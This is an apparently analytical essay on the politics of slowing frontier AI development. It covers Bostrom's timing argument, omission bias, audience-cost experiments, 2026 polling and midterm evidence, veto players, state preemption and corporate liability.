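The example counts people who die waiting for a cure as victims of the slowdown, and some people dispute this. Philosopher Nick Bostrom has made the harm from waiting central to the debate about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares developing it to risky surgery for a fatal condition. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette because a person can stay safe by refusing to play, whereas he thinks everyone now alive will die of ageing, disease or something else without superintelligence.

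Bostrom adopts a person-affecting stance, which here means counting the interests of people who already exist and leaving out those who might be born later. His simplest model compares launching superintelligence with never launching it. Suppose that people would live L more years on average without it and M years with it, unless a catastrophe kills everyone at once. If the chance of catastrophe is p, launching raises average life expectancy when

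(1 − p)M > L, or p < 1 − L/M

Bostrom's assumptions imply that superintelligence would make people's remaining lives about 33 times as long, which puts this threshold at 97 per cent. He does not conclude that a 97 per cent risk is acceptable, because the simple model leaves out how the gains are distributed and whether an extra year matters less to someone who already expects to live a thousand.

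A slowdown postpones the launch of superintelligence but does not cancel it. Roughly 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or about 0.75 per cent. If superintelligence would greatly extend life, a year's delay would deprive that share of people of the chance to live much longer. With a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe today, the delay would still raise average life expectancy if it cut the risk by more than about 0.6 percentage points. So even if only existing people count, the case for waiting depends on how much safer each year of delay makes AI. In Bostrom's fuller models, which allow for progress in safety, the best course is often to move quickly to highly capable AI and then pause briefly before full deployment. He warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

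Critics of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* object to how much its calculation leaves out. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as mostly an argument for acceleration, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances. In the online discussion of the paper, one reader worried that people would quote a narrow calculation as a general reason to hurry. Bostrom replied that he would not defend the person-affecting stance as correct overall, but that it could form part of a more plausible view. The surgery comparison also leaves out consent, since a patient can refuse an operation, but a company that builds superintelligence exposes everyone to the risk without asking them.

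In Bostrom's comparison, the surgery is the act, so somebody with omission bias would be reluctant to operate, much as some participants were reluctant to vaccinate. His argument does not depend on calling a delayed cure a harm, but other defenders of rapid development say that a government that slows AI harms patients. They argue that a patient is a victim if somebody stops the operation by holding a gun to the surgeon's head, and that a government does much the same when it forbids companies to develop a cure.

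Their opponents answer that people sue a factory whose pollution gave them cancer. Nobody sues a scientist for retiring a year before discovering a cure, or an agency for refusing a research grant. But both sides could accept that blocking other people's work differs from declining to contribute. By that standard, banning private AI development might harm patients, but cutting public funding for it does not.

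A regulator who shuts a medicine factory because its chemicals might poison the nearby town is a closer comparison than the surgeon, whose operation endangers only the patient. Patients may die without the medicine, partly because of the closure. Yet many people would hesitate to say that the regulator had killed them, because the patients had no right to a medicine whose production put the town at risk.

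The vaccination experiment gives some idea of how the public might judge deaths from disease during an AI slowdown. People accepted almost the same death rate when the vaccine killed children by giving them flu as when it killed them through side effects, so they did not excuse the act because the disease was familiar. They accepted a higher rate when the vaccine failed to protect a child. A patient who dies during a slowdown falls between these cases, because the government did not cause the disease but did delay the treatment.

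Calling the death a harm affects the decision only if harms deserve more weight than other losses of the same size. Someone who doesn't call it a harm can still count all 1,000 deaths.

### Whether the distinction should matter

Many philosophers and lawyers think that causing harm by acting is morally worse than causing it by not acting. Cushman and Young (2011) describe this view, known as the Doctrine of Doing and Allowing. On this view, a doctor who gives a terminally ill patient a lethal injection does something worse than a doctor who deliberately withholds life-prolonging treatment, a position the American Medical Association has taken in the past. Defenders also point to cases such as refusing to shoot one prisoner even though a dictator will then shoot ten others.

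Spranca and colleagues think such cases mislead. Refusing the dictator may be right because giving in would encourage similar threats, not because shooting is an act. Ritov and Baron argue that someone who must either kill five people or let ten die should kill the five, if chance picks the victims from the same population. Everyone in that population faces twice the risk if the person does nothing, so everyone would want the person to act. Baron adds that omission bias largely disappeared in one experiment when participants considered what the people affected would want.

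Their argument is harder to apply to AI because slowing development and continuing it would put different groups at risk. People who die waiting for cures are mostly ill already, while a disaster could kill anyone. Someone with a fatal disease might reasonably want faster development even if a slowdown would make most people safer. A government therefore cannot appeal to what everybody would want and has to decide how to weigh one group's lives against another's.

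Baron accepts a practical version of the distinction between acting and not acting. Societies give certain people authority over certain decisions, and outsiders who interfere can weaken that arrangement even when they mean well. This gives a private citizen a reason not to sabotage a data centre, but it does little to excuse a passive government, because protecting the public is already its job. Baron notes that patients expect their own doctor to read their test results but expect nothing of another doctor who happens to see them. If a government's duty to protect the public covers dangerous AI, a government that ignores the danger is more like the patient's own doctor leaving the results unread.

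## Which choice audiences punish

People can blame a leader for a decision and still vote for that leader's party because they care more about prices. So a president cannot tell from omission bias alone whether slowing AI or letting it continue is politically safer. Political scientists have measured how much support leaders lose for particular choices, mostly in hypothetical military crises, and the American midterm elections of November 2026 add some evidence about AI.

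### Broken threats and broken promises

An audience cost is the support a leader loses by saying one thing and doing another. Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, measured it by asking Americans about a country that invades its neighbour. Some participants read that the president stayed out, while others read that the president threatened to intervene and then did nothing. The United States stayed out in both versions, but approval was 16 points lower after the empty threat. Levy, McKoy and colleagues (2015), in *Backing Out or Backing In?*, note that 72 per cent of respondents put their disapproval down to the president's inconsistency.

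If people dislike inconsistency itself, they should also punish a president who promises to stay out of a war and then joins it. Levy and colleagues tested this in 2014 with 2,226 Americans recruited online and randomly divided into six groups of about 370. Two of the groups also read that the president had changed course because of new information and that military experts agreed.

| What the president said | What the president did | Approval | Approval with new information |
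|---|---|---|---|
| Would stay out | Stayed out | 51% | – |
| Would send troops | Stayed out ("backing out") | 29% | 65% |
| Would send troops | Sent troops | 53% | – |
| Would stay out | Sent troops ("backing in") | 41% | 51% |

Presidents who kept their word got almost the same approval whether they fought or not. Backing out lowered approval by 22 points (95 per cent confidence interval 16 to 30), and backing in lowered it by 12 (4 to 19). The penalty for backing in may not be reliable. *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?* (2022) describes a repeat of the experiment, run in the summer of 2021, in which participants again punished backing out but gave a president who backed in as much support as a consistent one.

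A broken promise to slow AI could resemble either case. Suppose a president promises to limit frontier models, then drops the idea and helps companies race. This fits the definition of backing out, because companies develop AI unless the government stops them, so the president promised to act and then didn't. It also resembles backing in, because the president promised to avoid a danger and then embraced it. If voters see it as backing out, the penalty should be closer to 22 points than to 12 or zero.

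The wording of the promise probably matters too. Levy and colleagues suggest that people punish a broken threat more than a broken promise to stay out because a threat specifies the event that will trigger action, whereas people may take a promise to stay out to mean "for now". Voters can check whether a president has kept a promise to halt training runs above a certain size, but not a promise of "responsible AI".

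Presidents who reversed course in either direction fared better when they cited new information. Those who cited it when backing out of a threat were more popular than those who had never made one. So a president who had promised rapid AI development might gain support by slowing it after a worrying safety test. A president who had promised restraint could escape punishment for speeding up by citing intelligence that China was catching up.

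### Recklessness and competence

The usual experiments compare a leader who makes an empty threat with one who makes no threat. People could disapprove of the first leader for not following through or for making the threat at all. *Decomposing Audience Costs* (Kertzer and Brutger, 2016) separated these reasons and found that people punish both inconsistency and belligerence, so earlier experiments may have overestimated how much people care about consistency.

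How much audiences punish each choice depends on who supports the leader. According to *A Dispositional Theory of Reputation Costs* (2018), hawks, who favour a tough foreign policy, worry that inconsistency will damage their country's reputation, while doves worry just as much about the damage from belligerence. The closest equivalent to belligerence in AI policy is racing ahead despite warnings. A president who openly refuses to slow AI does not lose support for inconsistency, but may lose voters who consider the refusal reckless.

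Voters may also care more about whether a leader seems competent than about either of these. Nomikos (2019), in *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy*, describes experiments, run with Nicholas Sambanis, in which perceived incompetence accounted for a 28 per cent drop in approval, far more than inconsistency did. Americans also disapproved of foreign leaders who made empty threats, even though those threats don't affect America's reputation. In another version, participants approved less of staying out if they had read that Pentagon advisers expected an intervention to succeed. By the same logic, a president who refuses to slow AI should lose more support if voters believe experts expect a slowdown to work, and a president who slows it should lose more if voters expect the only result to be China taking the lead.

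A leader's reputation also affects how easily they can choose restraint. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018), in *The Ratification Premium*, argue that dovish presidents have to offer more than hawkish ones to win support for arms control. Barack Obama, for example, backed about $85 billion of spending on the nuclear weapons complex over ten years while he sought the Senate's approval for the New START treaty in 2010. A president whom voters see as tough on China could probably slow AI with fewer concessions than one they see as soft, who might have to pair the slowdown with more military spending.

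### Why a prevented disaster earns no credit

In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Healy and Malhotra compared American election results with federal disaster spending. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for preparing for one, although Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar of preparedness was worth about $15 in avoided damage. People know when they have received relief, but nobody can identify which houses preparedness kept from flooding.

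Even careful voters would have trouble giving credit for preventing an AI disaster. Suppose that without a slowdown the risk is 2 per cent a year, and that voters think a slowdown is equally likely to halve the risk or to do nothing. A year then passes without a disaster. The chance of this was 99 per cent if the slowdown works and 98 per cent if it doesn't, so voters should raise their confidence that it works from 50 per cent to

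0.99 / (0.99 + 0.98) ≈ 50.3 per cent

After ten quiet years, audiences should be only about 52.5 per cent confident. By then they will also have seen ten years of slower progress.

This gives a leader who cares only about popularity little reason to act. Let c be the support that a slowdown costs for certain, D the support that a disaster would cost, and p and q the risk of disaster without and with the slowdown. If a disaster costs the leader the same whether or not the government had tried to prevent it, slowing AI pays only when

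(p − q)D > c

If a slowdown lowers a leader's approval by 3 points and a disaster would lower it by 40, the leader gains on average only if the slowdown cuts the risk of a disaster during their time in office by more than 7.5 percentage points. Halving a 2 per cent risk reduces the expected loss by only 0.4 points. A leader who stays out of a war also gets no credit for the disaster that never happened, but staying out usually requires no unpopular new policy.

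Voters can still give a leader credit before they know the outcome. Levy and colleagues never told participants how the crisis ended, yet 65 per cent approved of the president who cited new information and held back. A leader who publishes alarming test results and follows expert advice might earn similar approval for prudence, at least for a while.

These findings point to different political risks for three kinds of leader.

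| Finding | Leader who slows AI | Leader who refuses to | Leader who promises restraint, then races |
|---|---|---|---|
| People punish broken commitments (Tomz; Levy and colleagues) | No penalty unless the leader had promised otherwise | No penalty if the leader always refused | A penalty, probably larger for a specific promise |
| Some people punish belligerence (Kertzer and Brutger) | No penalty | Loses people who think racing is reckless | Loses those people too |
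| People judge competence (Nomikos) | A penalty if the slowdown seems pointless | A penalty if experts expected a slowdown to work | The same as for refusing |
| Doves pay more for arms control (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz) | A smaller price for a leader known to be tough | No clear prediction | No clear prediction |
| Voters overlook prevention (Healy and Malhotra) | Pays the cost and gets little credit | No penalty before a disaster, and possible credit for relief after it | The same as for refusing |

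Promising restraint and then racing is the politically riskiest of the three choices. Openly refusing restraint carries little political risk until something goes wrong, unless many voters already consider the refusal reckless.

### What people say about the pace of AI

Most Americans think AI is moving too fast. In a September 2026 poll of 2,140 people by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, 64 per cent said so, 27 per cent said the pace was about right and 8 per cent said it was too slow. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) adds that 67 per cent disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI. Democrats and Republicans were less divided than they are on many issues. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans chose "too fast".

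Changes in wording make only a modest difference to this answer. In Pew Research Center's February survey, the share who answered "too quickly" was almost the same as in the AP-NORC poll. *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that another 19 per cent thought the pace about right and 16 per cent were not sure. When Fox News asked registered voters about the *use* of AI, 6 in 10 said it was moving too quickly and 3 in 10 said it was moving at the right pace, according to its article *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*. The highest figure, 71 per cent, comes from a YouGov poll described in Çelebi's *Poll shows 71% of Americans think AI is progressing too quickly* (2026).

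Disapproval of the president depends more on how the question is worded. In *Trump and AI* (2026), a mid-September poll of 1,007 likely voters, respondents could say they were not sure, and 29 per cent did. Trump's handling of AI policy drew disapproval from 52 per cent, while 61 per cent disapproved of his performance as president. Much of the disapproval on AI may therefore come from people who dislike Trump anyway.

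Republicans, whose support Trump most needs, answered differently. Seventy-three per cent of them put safety ahead of innovation in AI, and only 28 per cent thought Trump did the same. Yet few held this perceived difference in priorities against him, with just 18 per cent disapproving of his AI policy and 42 per cent unsure.

Voters who want to punish a leader over AI also need somebody better to vote for. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 per cent trusted the Republicans more and 39 per cent said neither party could do a good job.

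### When the question names a price

When a poll asks about pace, people can favour slower AI without giving anything up. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) included a tradeoff, and 86 per cent backed independent safety standards for AI companies even if the standards slowed development. When asked what American companies should do, 30 per cent said they should stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, and another 47 per cent said they should slow down.

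Falling behind China is a more contentious consequence of slowing AI. Balara (2025), in *Fox News Poll*, reports a December 2025 survey in which 8 in 10 voters preferred careful development to manage risks, and 2 in 10 preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Caution was easy to choose because voters weren't told that it would mean losing the United States' lead.

People would like both AI safety and a lead over China, but most choose safety when they have to pick one. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports an April 2026 survey of 2,702 registered voters that made this trade-off explicit. A majority still preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. In an earlier survey by the same firm, a majority also wanted to keep America's lead and slow China's progress.

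But people seem less sure about slowing AI down than about stricter rules, which do not necessarily slow it. A Politico poll in September 2026 asked whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind to reduce the risk that AI destroys humanity. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that respondents were split, although 63 per cent thought there was a real possibility of AI destroying humanity. The Politico and Quinnipiac polls used different samples on different dates, so the wording may not explain all of the difference. Still, a president should not read the 86 per cent in the Quinnipiac poll as support for letting China move ahead.

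Fear of losing the lead may also be less common than politicians assume. According to Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 43 per cent of adults think it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, with 54 per cent of Republicans and 34 per cent of Democrats holding this view. Only 12 per cent believe that the United States is ahead of China now, while 36 per cent believe that China is ahead. If warned about losing the lead, people who think China is already ahead might conclude that a slowdown would do little harm, or that the country must hurry to catch up.

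### Preferences in seven countries

For *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Participants compared pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI. The proposals varied at random in whether they favoured safety or innovation, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. Because each proposal combined several features, the researchers could estimate how much each one mattered without asking about it directly.

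People chose safety-oriented proposals roughly 56 per cent of the time and innovation-oriented ones 44 per cent, a gap of 12 percentage points. The gaps for the other two features were about a quarter as large. The preference for safety appeared for AI in workplaces, policing and war, and it was strongest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States.

China is the important exception for a race between two powers. Chinese participants leaned toward safety, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.072). They also preferred national rules to international ones, while Americans had no clear preference between the two. A leader of either country who wanted to slow AI by treaty would find the public less enthusiastic about international rules than the public in Germany or Brazil.

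Across the seven countries combined, participants with high incomes, university-level education and professional or managerial jobs favoured safety less strongly than others did. This matters if elites have more influence over a leader than ordinary voters do, as in a machine regime. But the study did not survey anybody who could remove China's leader, such as members of the Politburo. The experiment also did not include a leader whom participants could punish. It measured which policy they preferred, and they lost nothing when a proposal they disliked won.

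### How much AI counted in the midterms

Many American voters said they acted on these opinions in November 2026. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which 56 per cent called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. But 90 per cent gave the same rating to government corruption, 89 per cent to the cost of living and 74 per cent to the war in Iran.

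When people had to choose one issue, few chose AI. In a survey that OpenAI paid for, data centres ranked 14th of 15 issues, with 3 per cent of registered voters considering them the most important. OpenAI might welcome that result, but a survey for the other side had a similar one. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) describes that survey, which was for an organisation launched by Alex Bores, a New York politician who wrote a state bill to regulate AI. Half of its respondents said that AI was moving too fast, yet AI came last on a list of 13 issues. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) reports that about 4 in 10 midterm voters named the economy as the country's most important issue.

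An experiment in the OpenAI survey helps explain the gap. The pollsters asked a random half of the sample how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote, and 57 per cent said "a lot" or "some". They first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and asked how much only if the answer was yes. In that half, 33 per cent said data centres had influenced them. Many people will say an issue influenced their vote unless they first have an easy chance to say it didn't.

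Even strong opposition did not always change a vote. According to Lundry, 62 per cent of Republicans in a CBS exit poll opposed a data centre in their community. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that Republicans who opposed one still voted mostly for Republican candidates.

### Data centres on the ballot

Voters opposed data centres much more clearly when they could vote on them directly. In 47 local votes across ten states, the side that wanted restrictions won 46, usually by a wide margin. In Wilmington, Ohio, about 80 per cent of voters chose to overturn four decisions that had opened farmland to data centres, even though the developer's deal had reportedly already collapsed.

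This is weaker evidence about slowing AI than it appears. Voters who reject a data centre withhold permission it already needs, whereas slowing frontier AI would require a new restriction. Voters also had local reasons to object. In the OpenAI survey, 23 per cent named higher electricity bills as their main worry about data centres, while 15 per cent named harm from AI.

The results also varied with the type of measure. The restrictive side averaged 79 per cent on measures about a specific project, but only 51 per cent on five measures that set up general procedures, such as a public vote on large developments, without mentioning data centres. A national system for overseeing AI would be much more like these general procedures than like a decision on a single local project, so it might be harder to win support for.

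Candidates who campaigned against data centres did well. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown beat Jon Husted for a Senate seat by about five points after running advertisements that called Husted "the face of data centers in Ohio". In Texas, Gina Hinojosa defeated Governor Greg Abbott after promising to halt approvals for new data centres. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) argues that anger over data centres helped Democrats win.

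It is hard to tell how much the issue of data centres helped these two candidates. Both were Democrats in a year when their party took control of Congress from an unpopular president's party, and they might have won without mentioning data centres. Lundry, who tracked all 47 local votes, concludes that the election was about affordability and that data centres were the part of it that voters could see. Politicians may still draw a stronger lesson. A Republican campaign memo in August reportedly called data centres "the anchor hanging around Husted's neck", and leaders respond to the punishment they expect from voters, whether or not it would come.

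### What AI money bought

Donors are a domestic audience too, and some of them tried to punish supporters of restraint. The two largest networks of AI-funded political groups were Leading the Future, whose donors include an OpenAI executive and investors in the company, and Public First, which favours regulation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which relays an analysis by The Intercept, the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries. They spent $21.3 million of this supporting or opposing Bores, a congressional candidate who lost the Democratic primary in June.

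Bores said that the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI". Other candidates can see from his defeat that a position on AI can attract millions of dollars in opposition. But the defeat does not show that voters punish candidates for wanting to regulate AI, because both sides spent money and the race was decided within one party in one district.

The groups were less successful in November. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that most of the Republicans they backed lost, including in South Carolina, their most expensive general-election contest. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, counted cryptocurrency and AI groups together and found that their side had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the next morning. Together they had spent $74.7 million on the losing side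 of those races and $28.3 million on the winning side.

Most of that money was probably not about AI. The Intercept found that, by late October, AI groups had put only 5 per cent of their direct spending into contested general-election races, so cryptocurrency groups must account for much of White's total. The AI groups had mostly chosen primaries and safe seats, where a win is weak evidence of what voters think of AI. The midterms do suggest that a candidate could oppose data centres and survive the industry's disapproval. They offer no similar evidence about a candidate who proposed to slow frontier AI and accept the downsides.

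### An experiment that would compare the two

None of these polls, elections and experiments compares the punishment for slowing AI with the punishment for an AI disaster. A survey experiment could, by adapting the design used by Tomz and by Levy and colleagues. Participants would read about a president deciding whether to limit the training of more capable AI models. Everyone would learn that government scientists expect a limit to halve the risk of a serious accident and to delay some medical treatments by a year. Nomikos identifies a flaw in earlier studies, which is that participants in different groups may make different guesses about the president's competence. Giving everyone the same forecast is meant to prevent this. The researchers would then randomly assign each participant to one of six endings.

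| Group | President's decision | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Limits training | 2,000 patients die who would have lived with the delayed treatments |
| 2 | Sets no limit | An AI accident kills 2,000 people |
| 3 | Limits training | No deaths are reported |
| 4 | Sets no limit | No deaths are reported |
| 5 | Limits training | Inspectors show that the limit stopped an accident that would have killed 2,000 people |
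| 6 | Limits training | An AI accident kills 2,000 people anyway |

The difference in approval between groups 1 and 2 would show which choice people punish more when the number of deaths is the same. Groups 3 and 4 would show whether people dislike either policy before it has done any visible harm. If group 5 approved much more than group 3, voters would reward prevention but would need to see proof of it. Comparing groups 2 and 6 would show whether a president who tried to prevent a disaster is punished less when one happens.

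When approval is near 50 per cent, an experiment needs about 3.92/d² people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of d between two groups at the usual significance threshold. Detecting a 10-point difference would take about 392 people per group, or roughly 2,350 in total, which is close to the size of the 2014 experiment. Detecting a 5-point difference would take about 9,400 in total.

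A second round could add a broken promise. Some participants would read that the president had pledged to limit training if models passed a stated danger threshold, but didn't limit it when they did. Others would read that the president had pledged never to limit training, but later limited it. Giving half of each group a reason for the reversal, such as a failed safety test or a Chinese breakthrough, would show which excuses voters accept.

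The researchers should also ask whether participants would still vote for the president against an opponent they disagreed with about the economy. Some Republicans opposed data centres but voted Republican anyway, and a question about approval alone would not identify them. In China, the survey would need to question senior party officials, because they are the people who could punish the leader, but they are unlikely to take part.

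## Why institutions that prevent wars can also prevent a slowdown

Even if a president is sure that voters would welcome slower AI, other people can often block a slowdown, just as they can block a war.

### Veto players and the reversion point

A veto player is a person or body whose agreement is needed to change policy. Tsebelis introduced the idea in *Decision Making in Political Systems* (1995) to compare how easily very different governments can change policy. An ordinary American law has three veto players: the House, the Senate and the president, although two thirds of each house can override the president. Britain usually has one, the governing party. Policy becomes harder to change as veto players become more numerous and their views grow further apart.

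The reversion point is the policy that stands if decision-makers fail to agree. Tsebelis (2000) calls it the status quo in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* and gives the example of a country that repeats last year's budget whenever parliament doesn't pass a new one. The reversion point is peace for a cabinet debating an invasion, but continued development for a legislature debating limits on private AI companies.

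Suppose that speeds of AI development run from 0, a complete halt, to 10, and that the present path is 8. Each veto player has an ideal speed and prefers whatever is closest to it. A player whose ideal is x, somewhere below 8, therefore accepts a new speed s only if

2x − 8 < s < 8

The table applies this to three veto players with invented ideal points and leaves out Congress's power to override the president. The last column shows what they would accept if the reversion point were 2, meaning that development would stay slow unless they agreed to speed it up.

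| Veto player | Ideal speed | Accepts if the reversion point is 8 | Accepts if the reversion point is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| House | 3 | 0 to 8 | 2 to 4 |
| Senate | 5 | 2 to 8 | 2 to 8 |
| President | 7 | 6 to 8 | 2 to 10 |
| All three | – | 6 to 8 | 2 to 4 |

All three want slower development than the present path, but nothing below 6 can pass. If the president's ideal were 8, no slowdown could pass, because every slower speed would be further from what the president wants. If the reversion point were 2, the House would set the limit and nothing above 4 could pass, even though nobody had changed their mind. Requiring companies to get a licence before training would move the reversion point in this way.

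Adding a veto player doesn't always make change harder. A fourth player with an ideal of 6 would accept anything from 4 to 8, which includes everything the president would accept, so this player's veto makes no difference. Tsebelis calls this absorption. On a single scale, only the veto of the player who wants the fastest development limits a slowdown.

The present path can also change. If development sped up to 10, the president in the example would accept any speed down to 4, so a slowdown that was impossible before could pass. Deadlock over AI might therefore break once development has gone well beyond what most of its supporters wanted. But a veto player who is happy at 10 would still block any slowdown, and Barnett's warning applies to the other veto players, because the technical means of restraint may have disappeared by the time they agree.

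Real AI bills deal with liability, state powers and competition with China as well as how much to slow AI, so they can't be placed on a single scale. The extra issues give veto players more to disagree about and more to trade with one another.

Evidence from other fields suggests that veto players preserve bad policies as well as good ones. Tsebelis cites a study by Daniel Treisman of inflation in 87 countries in the 1970s and 1980s. Federal countries tend to have many veto players, and inflation stayed low in the rich ones and high in the developing ones. Research on budget deficits found a similar pattern, in which Italy's debt stayed high and Switzerland's stayed low. Tsebelis concludes that people should want stability if they like the status quo and change if they don't, and says he is "surprised by how often people ignore this tautology".

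### How often four bodies agree

Suppose that four bodies must all agree before a government can act, and that each agrees with probability 0.6, independently of the others. The chance of action is

0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.13

So the government acts only 13 per cent of the time, although each body is more likely than not to say yes. The other 87 per cent of the time, peace continues if the proposal was a war, and AI development continues if it was a slowdown. Each body would have to favour the slowdown about 84 per cent of the time to give it an even chance.

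Now suppose that any one of the four can stop development alone. Development continues only if all four decline to stop it, so the chance that somebody does is

1 − (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4) ≈ 0.97

A ruler who needs nobody's agreement, and has the same 0.6 chance of favouring each proposal, would act 60 per cent of the time. Both wars and slowdowns would be more than four times as common as under the four bodies. But real rulers may not favour both equally. The leaders Weeks found to start more conflicts may like taking risks, and a leader who wanted a slowdown less than 13 per cent of the time would slow AI less often than the four bodies would.

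The four bodies are unlikely to decide independently, because their members read the same news and often belong to the same parties. A simple model assumes that all four follow one shared judgement with probability r and otherwise decide independently. The chance that all agree is then 0.6r + 0.13(1 − r), and r is also the correlation between any two bodies' decisions.

| Correlation between the bodies | Chance of a slowdown if all four must agree | Chance of a slowdown if any one can impose it |
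|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13% | 97% |
| 0.5 | 36% | 79% |
| 1 | 60% | 60% |

The rules matter less when the bodies have similar views. An alarming AI accident could push them all toward a slowdown and make it much easier to pass. But if two parties always took opposite sides on AI and each controlled one of the bodies, nothing on AI would pass. That is less likely for now because Democratic and Republican voters are less divided on the pace of AI than on many other issues.

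Vetoes could also help a slowdown last once it had passed, because repealing it would need the same agreement as passing it. But this also gives opponents a stronger reason to stop it from passing.

### Permission to slow down

The effect of a constraint depends on whether it requires someone to get permission beforehand, lets one actor stop something alone, or lets voters, courts or regulators punish a bad outcome afterward.

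| Constraint | Effect on starting a war | Effect on slowing AI | American examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission needed beforehand | Makes war less likely | Makes a slowdown less likely | Federal laws and treaties |
| Power to stop something alone | Makes war less likely | Makes a slowdown more likely | State laws and court orders |
| After-the-fact accountability | Makes leaders fear defeat | Makes companies and officials fear a disaster | Lawsuits and elections |

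Federal law is the clearest case where permission is needed beforehand. Senators can filibuster most bills, prolonging debate to prevent a vote, and ending a filibuster takes 60 of the 100 votes, so 41 senators can block a bill. Tsebelis uses this to explain why the political scientist David Mayhew counted about as many important laws when different parties controlled Congress and the presidency as when one party controlled both. Even a party that controls both nearly always needs some of its opponents' votes, because the minority party has enough senators to block a bill.

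The Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026, but they could not limit frontier models on their own. They would need Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate, and then either President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto.

A treaty with China to slow AI would face a higher barrier. The Constitution requires two thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty, so 34 can defeat one if all 100 vote. The Senate has approved intrusive agreements before. Barnett points to the START treaties, which let the United States and the Soviet Union inspect each other's nuclear sites despite deep distrust. A president can make some international agreements without the Senate, but a successor can usually abandon them more easily than a treaty.

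Companies can need permission too. Competition law restricts agreements between rivals, and AI companies have already met with one refusal of an antitrust waiver.

### What a state can do without Congress

A state can regulate companies that operate or sell there if its own legislature and governor agree. California, where several leading AI companies have their headquarters, has used this power. Its law SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. It also protects employees who report dangers. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

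SB 53 doesn't let California stop a training run. A stricter state law could, though a company might then move its training elsewhere. A state acting alone therefore has the most power over companies that can't easily leave or that need its customers.

Congress could remove much of this power through preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that the bill would make large developers address and disclose catastrophic risks. It would also prohibit states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models".

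The draft offered federal oversight in exchange for a three-year preemption of state laws. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), the draft required twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, but House Democrats rejected it within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) adds that a safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

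Senate negotiators went further in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. In the earlier example, replacing four bodies that could each stop development with one would lower the chance of a stop from 97 to 60 per cent. But this comparison overstates the states' power to stop development, because a state's order applies only where its law does, whereas a federal order would cover the whole country.

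Such a law would need the usual agreement only once. After that, a regulator could block individual models without asking Congress each time. Tsebelis notes that the United States already leaves monetary policy to an independent agency.

Federal preemption of state AI laws would also change the status quo, so the vetoes that obstruct a federal slowdown also protect SB 53. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, reports that members of both chambers had introduced dozens of bills to regulate AI or help the industry grow. As long as Congress cannot agree on one, states keep their power to act. People who want stricter rules therefore have a reason to prefer deadlock to a weak federal law, even though deadlock also prevents a strong one.

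### Liability after the harm

Tort law lets people who suffer harm sue whoever caused it, without waiting for Congress to pass an AI law. A company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them, and it can choose whether to do so through better safeguards or slower development.

Florida is testing how far existing law reaches. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) describes a June lawsuit that accuses the company of negligence, deceptive practices and creating a public nuisance, among other things. The Florida Attorney General is seeking up to $10,000 per violation and also wants to hold Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, personally liable. Personal liability could deter an executive who would treat a fine on the company as a business cost.

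Liability works less well when a disaster would cause more damage than the company could pay for, or would leave nobody alive to sue. Suppose a model has a 1 per cent chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, and its developer is worth $500 billion. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company expects to pay only $5 billion, because it can't lose more than it has. It would therefore refuse to spend $20 billion on removing the danger, even though doing so would spare society $100 billion in expected damage.

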